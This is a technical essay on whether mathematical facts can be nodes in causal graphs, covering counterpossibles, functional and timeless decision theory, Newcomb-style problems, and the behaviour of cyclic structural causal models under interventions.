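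The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed modelling grounding with structural equations, on the analogy with causation. In a passage quoted by *Grounding is not Causation*, which opposes the analogy, he calls grounding "something like metaphysical causation". With 1 for true and 0 for false, two of the equations might be

(p and q) = min(p, q)

(p or q) = max(p, q)

If p and q are both true, setting p to 0 makes "p and q" false, but setting "p and q" to 0 leaves p and q true. The second result is a contradiction in classical logic, and everything follows from a contradiction. But the equations only pass values along the arrows, so nothing else changes. We can distinguish the logic we use to calculate in the model from the logic of the situation it describes, but it is still hard to say what situation the model describes when p and q are true and "p and q" is false.

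Most philosophers take grounding to be asymmetric and transitive, although some dispute this. Those two properties rule out cycles. To use grounding for arithmetic, though, we also need to know which facts ground which. A natural candidate is the usual definition of multiplication:

m × 0 = 0

m × (n + 1) = (m × n) + m

This gives 678 × 987 one parent among the multiples of 678, namely 678 × 986, and the chain goes back to 678 × 0. The graph is infinite but has no cycles, and an intervention in the middle has a definite result. If we set 678 × 987 to 669168, 678 × 986 stays the same and 678 × 988 falls by 18, to 669846.

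But 987 × 678 is on a different chain, the one for multiples of 987, so it stays at 669186. If someone on Neptune entered the two numbers in the opposite order, the calculators would again give different answers. We could also define the same operation by building up the first number instead of the second, but then the intervention would change 679 × 987 and not 678 × 988. It is hard to see why only one of these definitions should give the true order of dependence.

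Philosophers have criticized the comparison with causation for other reasons too. *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways*, a reply to Schaffer, raises several concerns about whether structural equation models carry over smoothly to grounding. Andersen argues in *Running Causation Aground* that forcing causal modelling to fit grounding distorts the features that made it attractive, such as its inferential strength. The example of A and B supports this worry. Causal models are powerful largely because evidence can count against an arrow, and it is not clear what could count against an arrow between two theorems.

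*Mathematical Causation* argues, to the contrary, that mathematical constraint has the same structure as causation and behaves the same way under interventions, so we should call it causal. This argument may help justify arrows from mathematics to the physical world, such as those from O_P to the screens, but it does less to establish an order among mathematical facts.

### Supposing something impossible

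"If 678 × 987 were 669168, both screens would show 669168" is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. On David Lewis's influential account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is impossible, A is true in no possible world, so the counterfactual is automatically true. Timothy Williamson defends this view, called vacuism.

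Vacuism makes the claim about the screens true, but it also makes it true that both screens would be blank. A deterministic agent that will in fact take one box faces the same difficulty. Under vacuism, it is true that the opaque box would be empty if the agent's computation returned "take both", and also true that the box would be full.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares ask agents to suppose a mathematical falsehood without explaining how to calculate the probabilities that follow. He knows of no good models for supposing impossible propositions.

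Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime in order to prove that there isn't one. In such a proof, they accept everything that follows from the supposition, including a contradiction. Schwarz points out that if an agent reasoned this way about its own output, it could conclude that the box would be empty, that the box would hold a million dollars, and that the box would contain a round square.

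A possible reply is that a decision maker uses counterfactuals for a different purpose. *Against Vacuism* distinguishes two projects that use counterfactuals, one of which is to find out whether the antecedent is true or to show that it is false. A proof by contradiction belongs to that project, but an agent comparing its options wants to know what each would lead to. *Against Vacuism* also argues that if we genuinely consider impossible worlds, counterpossibles differ in truth value, as they seem to in science.

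An impossible world is a way things could not be. Unlike a possible world, it need not include everything that follows from what is true in it, so a world where 678 × 987 is 669168 need not contain round squares. This prevents explosion, but we still have to decide which impossible worlds are most like ours. In one, the product is 669168 and both screens show it, which keeps the link between the product and the screens. In another, the product is 669168 but both screens still show 669186, which keeps more of the physical facts. To prefer the first, we must already think that the link matters more, as the modeller did when she drew arrows from O_P to the screens.

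Schwarz also argues that supposing a false output makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false. The agent's probabilities then violate the rule that anything that follows from a certainty must also be certain.

But the inspector violates this rule before she supposes anything, because she is certain of the axioms and yet gives 669168 a probability of one half. Any theory that allows logical uncertainty has to tolerate some incoherence of this kind, so the problem is not specific to counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that they can easily adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that derives expected utility maximization from more basic principles. Schwarz's point does count against this claim, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

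His remaining worry is how much else changes when an agent supposes that a function returns a different output. An ordinary counterfactual is about a particular event, but a supposition about a function applies every time anyone computes it. If the function actually returns one act in problem P and another in problem P′, an agent that supposes a different output in P needs to know whether it may keep the output in P′ fixed. If it may not, it could choose an act in P because of the advantages of a different act in P′. The formula with policies partly answers this question, because an agent can compare two policies that differ only in P.

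A reader of Schwarz's post described a harder case. Three identical autopilots vote on every movement of a plane's controls, many times a second. If an autopilot considers only the effects of its own vote, that vote hardly ever matters, because the other two outvote it. If it supposes a different output for the function they share, all three votes change, which seems right. But then it must also suppose that they voted differently at earlier, nearly identical moments, which contradicts the instrument readings, so the reader expected the plane to crash.

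Schwarz did not see why it would crash, since we can evaluate counterfactuals that we know to be false. But he thought it crazy to choose an act by looking only at a situation one is sure is not real. A modeller can reduce the problem by including the time and the instrument readings among the function's inputs. Each moment then has its own logical node, but she has to decide again which nodes change together.

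Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". That supposition would probably be enough when a predictor has examined the agent's character. It seems too weak for two agents who have never met but run the same computation, which is the case Yudkowsky wanted logical nodes to handle.

In 2022, another reader claimed that functional decision theory passes every test one could write as a program. Schwarz replied that the theory was still only a sketch, whereas causal and evidential decision theory have fully precise formulations.

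### Changing arithmetic a little

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) offer a more detailed procedure for reasoning about altered mathematics. They use counterfactuals to understand how mathematical facts help explain physical ones. In their procedure, we decide what to hold fixed, change the fact we are interested in, and follow the consequences through everything else.

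Baron and colleagues begin with an argument that it is hopeless to reason about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 12 would be 13, because 5 + 7 is 12. Subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1, and then all numbers would be equal. Baron and colleagues reply that this argument holds too much fixed, like arguing that if John had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one, blue would be green.

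They propose making the change and checking whether a contradiction follows. If it does, we hold less of mathematics fixed and try again, until we find the most we can keep without a contradiction. If there are several ways to do this, we choose the one that suits our purposes. We could instead adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement, but they think this is often unnecessary.

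Their main example is North American cicadas, some of which have 13-year life cycles and others 17-year ones. Both numbers are prime, which helps the insects avoid predators that also have periodic life cycles. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, but one with a 13-year cycle coincides only with those that have cycles of 1 or 13 years.

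Baron and colleagues consider what would follow if 13 had the factors 2 and 6. They replace multiplication with a function they call multiplication*, which gives the same results except that it takes 2 and 6 to 13 instead of 12. They also hold fixed the link between numbers and the lengths of life cycles. A 13-year cycle would then coincide with two-year and six-year cycles, so cicadas would not have evolved it. Giving 12 the extra factors 5 and 7 would not stop cicadas from evolving a 13-year cycle, because it would only make a 12-year cycle even worse. So on this account, some counterpossibles are true and others are false.

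Multiplication* still conflicts with the rest of arithmetic. It makes 2 × 6 equal to 13, but 2 × 5 plus 2 is 12, so the distributive law fails. Baron and colleagues accept that contradictions may keep appearing and propose to deal only with those that matter for the question being asked. They point out that when we ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock, we don't usually worry about how her arm could have swung without throwing it.

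*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* objects that this procedure changes the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues discuss the related worry that we would only be changing what the word "17" refers to. They reply that if 17 were not prime, it would still lie between 16 and 18. They also note that we can consider both the truth and the falsity of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, although one of these is impossible.

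The inspector likewise considers two possible products of the same multiplication. But she doesn't yet know which is correct, and wondering about that is easier to make sense of than supposing a different product once she knows the answer.

Baron and colleagues also draw the kind of graph that a causal order for mathematics would need. Its 20 nodes are statements about numbers, cicadas and predators. "13 is prime" and "17 is prime" have arrows to "13 and 17 each have no factor in common with 2 or 3", which leads to the cicadas' life cycles. If we set the statement about common factors to false, the two statements about primes stay true and the life cycles change. This change follows the same rules as an intervention on a predator.

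However, we could also defend the opposite arrows. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square roots of 13 and 17 are both less than 5. We can therefore show that 13 and 17 are prime by checking that neither is divisible by 2 or 3. If the arrows followed this order, setting the middle statement to false would make at least one of the two numbers composite.

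Baron and colleagues draw their arrows in the order of the explanation they are modelling. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2020) extends the approach to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. If mathematicians agreed on which facts explain which, that order might determine the direction of the arrows, which probabilities cannot do.

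The procedure is less helpful for settling disputes about decisions. Baron and colleagues assume that the counterfactuals about cicadas are true, then work out what we must hold fixed to make them true. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about the counterfactuals themselves.

The choice of what to hold fixed also matters more when the supposed change is to a mathematical fact. Baron and colleagues keep the link between numbers and cicada life cycles but let other links between mathematics and the world break. Otherwise a change in arithmetic might alter the law of gravity, so that galaxies never formed and there were no cicadas. An agent that supposes a different output for its computation must likewise choose which links to keep. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if it keeps the links to both its action and the prediction, but takes both boxes if it keeps only the link to its action.

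### Doing without the graph

Drescher asked why an agent would still need a causal graph if these problems were solved and it could evaluate any mathematical counterfactual. It could describe its whole situation as a mathematical object and ask directly whether it would get $1,000,000 if its computation returned "take one box". Dai said this was basically his own approach. He thought a module for mathematical counterfactuals was necessary and sufficient, and did not understand what the rest of timeless decision theory was for.

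Yudkowsky answered that he was dividing Dai's mathematical intuition module into two parts. One part invents a causal graph, a step he admitted was "still magic". The other works out what follows from setting a node, using a method Pearl had already explained. Yudkowsky agreed that the graph might be unnecessary for an agent that could run everything outside itself as a program. But a real agent's computer affects its surroundings, if only through the gravity of its transistors, and the agent cannot calculate all those effects before it finishes calculating its own behavior.

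He also thought that the agent would need some rule against bad inferences, with or without a graph. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot President Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else did. But if Oswald had not shot him, probably nobody else would have. Drescher's agent with seven actions needs the same distinction. If it learned that it had chosen action 6, it could conclude that action 6 was the best, but it could not conclude this from supposing that it chooses action 6.

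Dai replied that his agent could make this inference safely if it did so only while predicting the consequences of action 6. The inference might be useful, since it suggests that a similar agent facing the same decision would also choose action 6. The agent then drops the assumption and calculates the predicted outcome's value, which is still 6. This resolves the example, but only if the module predicts correctly.

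Soares and Fallenstein make the same case against the graph. If an agent could work out how its choice of policy affects every other algorithm, it could apply that method to its environment, which is itself an algorithm that computes an outcome. They describe a version that replaces counterfactuals with proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, trying the policies for each one in turn, and returns the first policy for which ordinary arithmetic proves "if the agent's algorithm returns this policy, this outcome follows". Nobody has to find the copies of the agent in advance, because the proof has to account for them.

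Explosion can recur because the "if" is a material implication. Suppose the method evaluates an agent that always returns Low, in a game where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Arithmetic proves that this agent does not return Med, so it also proves that if the agent returns Med, it gets 3. If the method tries Med first, it recommends Med as the best policy, although High is worth more.

The method avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the method will not return a certain policy. Arithmetic would then also prove that returning this policy leads to the best outcome, so the method would return it after all. If arithmetic is consistent, there can be no such proof, and the method chooses the best policy whose outcome is provable.

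This only works when there is a proof of what each policy leads to, which is a problem if outcomes involve chance. Soares and Fallenstein consider using expected utility conditional on the agent's policy instead. But a policy that a deterministic agent does not choose has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined. They conclude that someone would still have to explain which laws of logic fail when an algorithm returns something it does not return, and how that failure affects other algorithms.

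## What a cycle does to a causal graph

Mathematical facts have no agreed order, so a modeller who draws arrows between them may end up with a cycle. Cycles also occur in ordinary causal models. For example, the price of a product affects how much of it people buy, which in turn affects the price. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out what cycles do to a causal graph, and most of their results apply whatever the nodes stand for.

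In a cycle no variable comes first, so the modeller cannot work from parents to children and must find values that satisfy all the equations at once. There may be one such solution, several or none.

### No solution, one or many

Consider again the two people who copy each other, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting:

X = Y

Y = X

Either both act or neither does. The equations have two solutions, and nothing in the model determines which one occurs. Now suppose that the second person does the opposite of the first:

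X = Y

Y = 1 − X

The equations have no solution. If X is 1, the second equation makes Y 0, and the first then makes X 0. If X is 0, the same steps make X 1.

A single loop of yes/no variables can have two solutions, none, or exactly one. To find out which, we can try each value of one variable and apply the equations once round the loop. If the result always matches the value we started with, there are two solutions. If it is always the opposite, there are none. If both starting values give the same result, there is exactly one solution, and some variable in the loop ignores the one before it, so the loop is broken at that point.

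A graph can have a cycle even if the dependencies around it never all hold at once. Suppose two clerks each write down a 0 or a 1 every day, and a coin decides which of them is in charge. The clerk in charge writes whatever he likes and the other copies him. Each clerk sometimes depends on the other, so the graph needs arrows in both directions. But on any day only one of them copies, so the equations have exactly one solution.

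With numerical variables, a loop can have exactly one solution even when every link is active. Take two numbers that affect each other:

X = aY + U

Y = bX + V

Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = abX + aV + U, so

(1 − ab)X = U + aV

If ab is not 1, we can divide by 1 − ab:

X = (U + aV) / (1 − ab)

Y = (V + bU) / (1 − ab)

If ab is not 1, the pair of equations has exactly one solution for any values of the error terms. If ab is 1, the left side of the earlier equation is zero for every X, so the pair has no solution unless U + aV is also zero, in which case any value of X works.

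The product ab measures the strength of the loop, because a change of 1 in X comes back round as a change of ab. With a = b = 0.5, U = 3 and V = 0, the solution is X = 4 and Y = 2. Without feedback X would be 3, and successive trips round the loop add 0.75, then 0.1875, and so on, so that X approaches 4. With a = b = 2 and the same U and V, the solution is X = −1 and Y = −2. These values satisfy both equations, but if we start with X = 3 and keep going round the loop, X becomes 15, then 63, and never reaches −1. So the equations may have a solution that no actual feedback process would reach.

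### The product of probabilities

The usual factorisation can also fail in a cycle. Suppose two people each copy the other with probability 0.9 and otherwise do the opposite. With one factor per node, the probability of each outcome would be P(X | Y) × P(Y | X):

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The entries add up to 1.64, so they cannot be probabilities.

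The error terms give each person a 0.1 probability of making a mistake, independently of the other. If neither makes a mistake, they copy each other and there are two solutions. If both do, each does the opposite of the other, and there are again two solutions. If only one does, there is no solution. The probability that neither or both make a mistake is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the average number of solutions is 0.82 × 2 = 1.64.

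*Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) proves that for variables with finitely many values, the factorisation holds only if the average number of solutions is exactly 1. An average of 1 doesn't guarantee exactly one solution every time. For example, if X always copies Y, and a fair coin decides whether Y copies or reverses X, there are two solutions half the time and none the other half.

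Ferradini and colleagues also propose a way to assign probabilities whenever the equations have a solution for at least some values of the error terms. In effect, the modeller cuts the loop, guesses a random value at the cut, works through the equations, and keeps only the runs in which the value that returns to the cut matches the guess. For the two unreliable copiers, this divides every entry in the table by 1.64.

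The result is a proper distribution, but it differs from the original description. It excludes every case in which exactly one person makes a mistake, so the two people's mistakes are no longer independent. The two people now match with probability 1.62/1.64, or about 0.988, although each was supposed to copy correctly only 90% of the time.

Even well-behaved loops have a further problem with their factors. Pearl and Dechter (1996) point out in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* that the joint distribution of a feedback system is not the product of each variable's distribution conditional on its parents. For example, on a day when the first clerk copies the second, their numbers always match, so each number is certain given the other. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives 1 for "both write 0" and 1 for "both write 1", which add up to 2. If the second clerk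 is equally likely to write either number, the correct probabilities are one half each. To get them, the second clerk's factor has to describe how he chooses his number, and he ignores the first clerk when he does. In an acyclic graph with independent error terms, the distribution we would observe for a variable given its parents is the one its equation produces from their values, but in a cycle the two can differ.

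### Interventions that break a loop or leave one exposed

An intervention deletes arrows and never adds any, so it can break a cycle but cannot create one. In the contradictory pair above, do(X = 1) removes the equation X = Y and leaves Y = 1 − X, so Y is 0 and the contradiction disappears.

An intervention can also have the opposite effect. Suppose three yes/no variables have these equations:

X = Y

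Y = X if Z is 0, and 1 − X if Z is 1

Z = X

If Z were 1, the first two equations would contradict each other. Z must therefore be 0, which makes X and Y 0 as well. The model has exactly one solution, but it doesn't always keep it:

| Intervention | What remains | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| none | all three equations | one: X = Y = Z = 0 |
| do(X = 1) | Z = 1, Y = 0 | one |
| do(Z = 0) | X = Y, Y = X | two |
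| do(Z = 1) | X = Y, Y = 1 − X | none |

Before the intervention, the arrow from X to Z kept Z at the only value consistent with the rest of the model. Setting Z directly removes that arrow but leaves the loop between X and Y.

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with numbers:

X = Y + U_1

Y = X + Z + U_2

Z = −X + U_3

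Here X and Y form a loop of strength 1, which would normally have no solution, but Z cancels X in the second equation and leaves Y = U_2 + U_3. After do(Z = 1), the first two equations have a solution only if U_1 + U_2 = −1, which has probability zero if the error terms are normally distributed. Adding a second intervention, do(Y = 1), breaks the remaining loop, and the model has a solution again.

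A cyclic model that has exactly one solution before an intervention may have none or several after it, so checking only the original model is not enough. This matters for a decision theory, which uses the model mainly to calculate the effects of interventions.

### When d-separation fails

Spirtes (1995), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, proved that d-separation remains valid in a cyclic model if the equations are linear and the error terms are independent. He also found a nonlinear model in which it fails:

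X = U_X

Y = U_Y

Z = W × Y + U_Z

W = Z × X + U_W

The graph has the arrows X → W, Y → Z, Z → W and W → Z. The four error terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose someone knows Z and W. Two paths connect X and Y. Knowing W blocks the path X → W → Z ← Y, because the arrows do not meet at W. Knowing Z blocks the path X → W ← Z ← Y for the same reason. By d-separation, X and Y should be independent given Z and W, but they are not.

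The strength of this loop is X × Y, so the solution for Z is

Z = (U_Z + U_W × Y) / (1 − X × Y)

and the one for W has the same denominator. When X × Y is close to 1, the loop greatly amplifies the error terms, and Z and W are rarely both close to zero. If someone observes that both are close to zero, she has evidence that X × Y is not close to 1. If she then learns that X is 1, she should think it less likely than before that Y is close to 1. If she learns instead that X is −1, she should think it less likely that Y is close to −1. X therefore carries information about Y. This does not happen in a linear model, because the strength of the loop is a fixed number and the observations reveal nothing about it.

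*Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Forré and Mooij, 2017) introduced a more cautious test called σ-separation. It treats colliders as d-separation does, but a known variable where the arrows do not meet blocks a path only if one of its arrows on the path points to a variable from which no arrows lead back. In the model above, W points to Z, and Z leads back to W, so knowing W no longer blocks X → W → Z ← Y. Z, where the arrows meet, is also known, so the path is open and the test does not imply that X and Y are independent. In an acyclic graph no arrows lead back, so the two tests agree.

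The idea comes from a repair Spirtes suggested. He replaced the arrows inside each loop with acyclic ones and added arrows from each outside parent of a loop variable to every variable in that loop. X and Y then both have arrows to Z and W, and knowing these common effects connects X and Y in the usual way.

### A contradiction downstream

For variables with separate values, such as yes and no, Pearl and Dechter claimed that ordinary d-separation works as long as the error terms always determine exactly one solution. Neal (2000), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, refuted this with a counterexample. In a slightly simpler form, A and B are fair coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. P and Q copy each other, and K and L form a second loop:

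P = Q

Q = P

K = 0 if P = (A xor B), and 1 − L otherwise

L = K

The last two equations contradict each other unless P equals A xor B, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they agree. The copying loop alone would allow P to be either 0 or 1, but only one value avoids the contradiction, so the whole model always has exactly one solution.

The only path between the coins is A → K ← B, and K is an unobserved collider, so d-separation implies that the coins are independent given P. But anyone who knows P and A can work out B. Turning over coin A by hand also changes P, even though no directed path leads from A to P, because P has to take a value that avoids a contradiction downstream.

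σ-separation does not help, because it also treats the unobserved collider as blocking the path. The model needs a stronger condition than having one solution overall. Pearl suggested one to Neal: if we keep recomputing each variable from its parents in some suitable order, the values must settle on the solution wherever they start. In the example, P and Q keep the wrong value if they start with it, and K and L then flip back and forth forever.

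*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition that does not refer to any process. For discrete variables, d-separation is valid if every group of variables that includes all its own ancestors has exactly one solution by itself. P and Q form such a group, but they have two solutions. For σ-separation to be valid, every set of mutually reachable variables must have exactly one solution for each combination of inputs from outside the set.

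Ferradini and colleagues offer another test, p-separation, for models that don't meet these conditions. It works for any model that has solutions and whose variables have finitely many values. In outline, the modeller cuts the loops open, guesses the values at the cuts, and treats it as known that each guess matched the value that came back around. In the example, whether the guess for K and L matches depends on both coins, so the coins become connected once the match is known.

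### Cyclic models that behave well

Bongers and colleagues also identify a class of cyclic models, called "simple" models, that avoids most of these problems. A model is simple if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution when all the other variables are held fixed at any values. This may fail only for a set of error-term values that has probability zero.

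All acyclic models are simple. So are the clerks' model and the linear pair, provided that ab is not 1. The three-variable yes/no model above isn't, because once Z is fixed, X and Y have either two solutions or none.

Any intervention on a simple model leaves a simple model, because the intervention fixes some of the variables and the condition already covers solving for the rest with those values held fixed. Questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals therefore all have definite answers, and σ-separation is valid. The condition is very restrictive for a single loop of yes/no variables, since the loop has to be broken somewhere for every setting of the variables outside it.

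Recent work has looked for conditions that are easier to check. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) proves that a model is simple if its equations form a contraction, which means that applying them once brings any two sets of values closer together by at least some fixed factor. Applying them repeatedly then leads to the same solution from any starting point. The linear pair with a = b = 0.5 is a contraction.

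The paper also studies interventions that keep a variable's equation but rescale its result and add a constant, and proves that they preserve solvability. The rescaling must be limited, because multiplying the result of the first equation in that linear pair by 4 would raise the strength of the loop from 0.25 to 1.

*SCOUT* (2026), a method for discovering cyclic graphs from data, requires the equations to be contractions both before and after an intervention. Its interventions may alter an equation without deleting it, and a simple model may not stay simple after such a change. Similarly, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) calls a cyclic model interventionally solvable only if a solution exists after each intervention.

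### Merging the nodes in a loop

The modeller can also remove the cycle instead of controlling it. She groups nodes that can reach each other along the arrows, then merges each group into a single node. The resulting graph is always acyclic, because if a cycle passed through several merged nodes, all the variables inside them could reach one another, and she would already have merged them.

A collapsed loop of implications has a single truth value, but when a cycle in a causal graph is collapsed, the new node's value must include the value of every merged variable. In Spirtes's model, for example, X and Y both have arrows to a node whose value is the pair (Z, W).

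Merging does not solve the equations. The merged node for the two copiers can be (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the probabilities of these values have to come from outside the equations. The merged node for the contradictory pair has no possible value.

The modeller also can no longer intervene on the individual variables. In the linear pair with a = b = 0.5, U = 3 and V = 0, do(X = 10) gives Y = 5. The merged node does not record which equation determines which variable, so she can set the whole pair but cannot set X alone and calculate Y.

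She might try to separate the variables again by using the solved equations, which give X and Y directly from the error terms:

X = (U + 0.5V) / 0.75

Y = (V + 0.5U) / 0.75

This model has no cycle and gives the right probabilities for anything we might observe. But do(X = 10) now leaves Y at 2, because X no longer appears in the equation for Y. Bongers and colleagues use Spirtes's model to make the same point, that a cyclic model and its solved version can give the same probabilities for every observation but different results for interventions. To get the interventions right, the modeller needs the original equations, which contain the cycle.

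### Unrolling a loop over time

For physical systems there is usually a better repair, which is to give each variable a separate node for each moment. If two people each copy what the other did a minute ago, the equations are

X at time t + 1 = Y at time t

Y at time t + 1 = X at time t

Every arrow runs from an earlier moment to a later one, so the graph cannot have a cycle. The starting values also determine what the original equations, which had no times, left open. If both people start by acting, both continue. If only one does, they alternate every minute, which the original equations did not allow.

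Unrolling also removes the contradiction in the second pair, where Y does the opposite of X. Starting from (0, 0), the pair goes to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), then repeats. An old-fashioned electric bell works similarly. Current flows when a contact is closed, and the current pulls the contact open. This would be a contradiction without times, but in the actual bell the contact opens and closes repeatedly, which makes the bell ring.

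Spirtes describes a cyclic graph of a feedback process as a compact way of writing an infinite acyclic graph of this kind. Economists often use cyclic equations for a process that has already settled. If we unroll the linear pair from (0, 0) with a = b = 0.5, U = 3 and V = 0, it goes to (3, 0), (3, 1.5), (3.75, 1.5) and (3.75, 1.875), and approaches the solution (4, 2). With a = b = 2, the values grow without limit, so the process never reaches the state that the cyclic equations describe.

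Mathematical facts don't come from such a process. The product of 678 and 987 is the same at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m., so separate nodes for different times would have nothing to represent. If two mathematical facts each seemed to depend on the other, there would be no starting values to determine which of two solutions holds, and a contradiction between them could not become an oscillation.

A modeller could put times on something related to the facts, such as someone's probabilities for the product, which may change as she works on it. A graph of those changes can be acyclic, but intervening on it changes what she believes at some moment and leaves the product the same. The steps of a computation also have an order, but this helps only if there is a first step that doesn't need a later result. Two programs that each begin by running the other have no such step, so neither ever returns an answer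 and there is no value to put in either node.

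## Whether a cycle can pass through logical and physical nodes

Unrolling a graph over time can remove a cycle between physical variables but not one between mathematical facts, so it matters which kinds of node a cycle can contain. The reader who asked in 2009 why Yudkowsky's graph would always be acyclic was thinking of a cycle with both kinds. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the arrow from the decision D to the prediction seems to run backwards in time, because the predictor fills the boxes before the chooser decides. Perhaps a path could go back in time along a logical arrow and return along physical ones.

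Another participant answered that logical nodes can point to physical nodes, but not the other way around. The participant added that it makes no sense to say a logical arrow points backwards in time, because a logical node has no position in time.

### What the one-way rule implies

If a cycle contained both a physical node and a logical node, following its arrows from the physical node would eventually lead to the logical one. At some step, an arrow would have to go from a physical node to a logical node, which the rule forbids. Any cycle therefore contains only logical nodes or only physical nodes.

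If physical causes always come before their effects, the physical nodes cannot form a cycle either. The whole graph is then acyclic as long as the logical nodes form no cycle among themselves, because the modeller can list the logical nodes first, with parents before children, and then the physical nodes in order of time. The calculator graph meets this condition because it has only one logical node. The graph for Newcomb's problem also meets it, since arrows lead from D to an early prediction and a late action, but no path leads back to D.

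An arrow can't run from a physical node to a logical one, because it would imply that changing something in the physical world could change the result of a fully specified computation, which is impossible. Still, some familiar situations look like exceptions.

### Apparent exceptions

Someone who reads 669186 on a working calculator learns what 678 × 987 is. This changes only the reader's belief, which is a physical state of their brain, so the graph needs no arrow from the screen to the product.

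Now suppose that someone presses the wrong key and the calculator multiplies 679 by 987 instead of 678 by 987. The keypress changes which product the screen shows, from 669186 to 670173, but it does not change the value of 678 × 987. The modeller needs one logical node for each multiplication and an arrow from the keypress to the screen.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats decisions in the same way. In his example, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and likely to die of throat abscesses, although gum itself gives some protection:

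| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

The gene appears to affect a decision, which would be an arrow from a physical node to a logical one. In the version Yudkowsky draws, people without the gene run a decision procedure, E, that returns "avoid gum", and people with it run a different procedure, X, that returns "chew gum". The gene does not change what either procedure returns. Its arrow goes to the person's action, which copies X's output if the gene is present and E's if it is absent. Yudkowsky calls this kind of switch a gating variable.

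If a carrier supposes that X returns "avoid gum", she therefore expects all carriers to avoid gum and more of them to die. The supposition does not make her less likely to have the gene.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same method in a detailed version of the smoking lesion problem. The lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and so which of two decision computations controls its body. The agent cannot tell which one it is running. If the lesion has probability p, setting the output of the smoking-lover's computation to "smoke" is worth p × $1,000, because that computation controls the action only when the lesion is present.

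Observations are a harder test of the rule because an agent's decision can depend on what it sees, and what it sees sometimes depends on its decision.

### Transparent boxes

In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent looks into the large box before it chooses. A modeller who uses a single node for the decision might draw

D → prediction → contents → observation → D

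This is the kind of cycle that worried the reader. The arrow from the observation to D breaks the one-way rule because D is not a proper logical node. "What the agent decides" is not a fully specified computation, since its input, the observation, has not been specified.

Once we fix the input, there are two computations. D_full is what the agent's decision procedure returns when it sees a full box, and D_empty is what it returns when it sees an empty one. Let R be the prediction, B the contents of the large box, O the observation and A the action:

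R = D_full

B = full if R is "one box", and empty otherwise

O = B

A = D_full if O is full, and D_empty if O is empty

Arrows run from D_full to R and A, from D_empty to A, and along the path R → B → O → A. None of them leads back to a logical node, so the graph no longer has a loop, and the observation is now a gating variable, like the gene.

The equation for R follows a rule that Drescher states in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. The predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box, and fills the real box if the simulated agent takes only that one. A predictor could instead simulate only the empty case, which replaces the equation with R = D_empty. The graph stays acyclic, but the payoffs change. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* gives names to the four possible policies:

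| Policy | Takes if full | Takes if empty | Payoff if the predictor simulates "full" | Payoff if the predictor simulates "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | large box | large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | large box | both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | both | both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | both | large box | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Each policy has exactly one outcome under each rule. The rebel does worst under Drescher's rule, because it finds an empty box and takes only that box. It does best under the other rule.

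The agent described by Yudkowsky and Soares uses its observation only to select the node it will set. When it sees a full box, it sets D_full. Suppose the predictor simulates the full case and is right 99% of the time, and let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. The two settings are worth:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
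- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Taking one box is better for every value of q. In the second calculation the large box is probably empty, and if it is, D_full does not control the agent's body.

Yudkowsky and Soares find the same structure in an older puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if she judges that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and her judgments are 99% accurate. Whether he pays depends on whether he reaches the city, which depends on her judgment about whether he would pay. Here too the loop disappears if the logical node is what he would do once in the city, because the driver can assess that while he is still in the desert. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is inconsistent.

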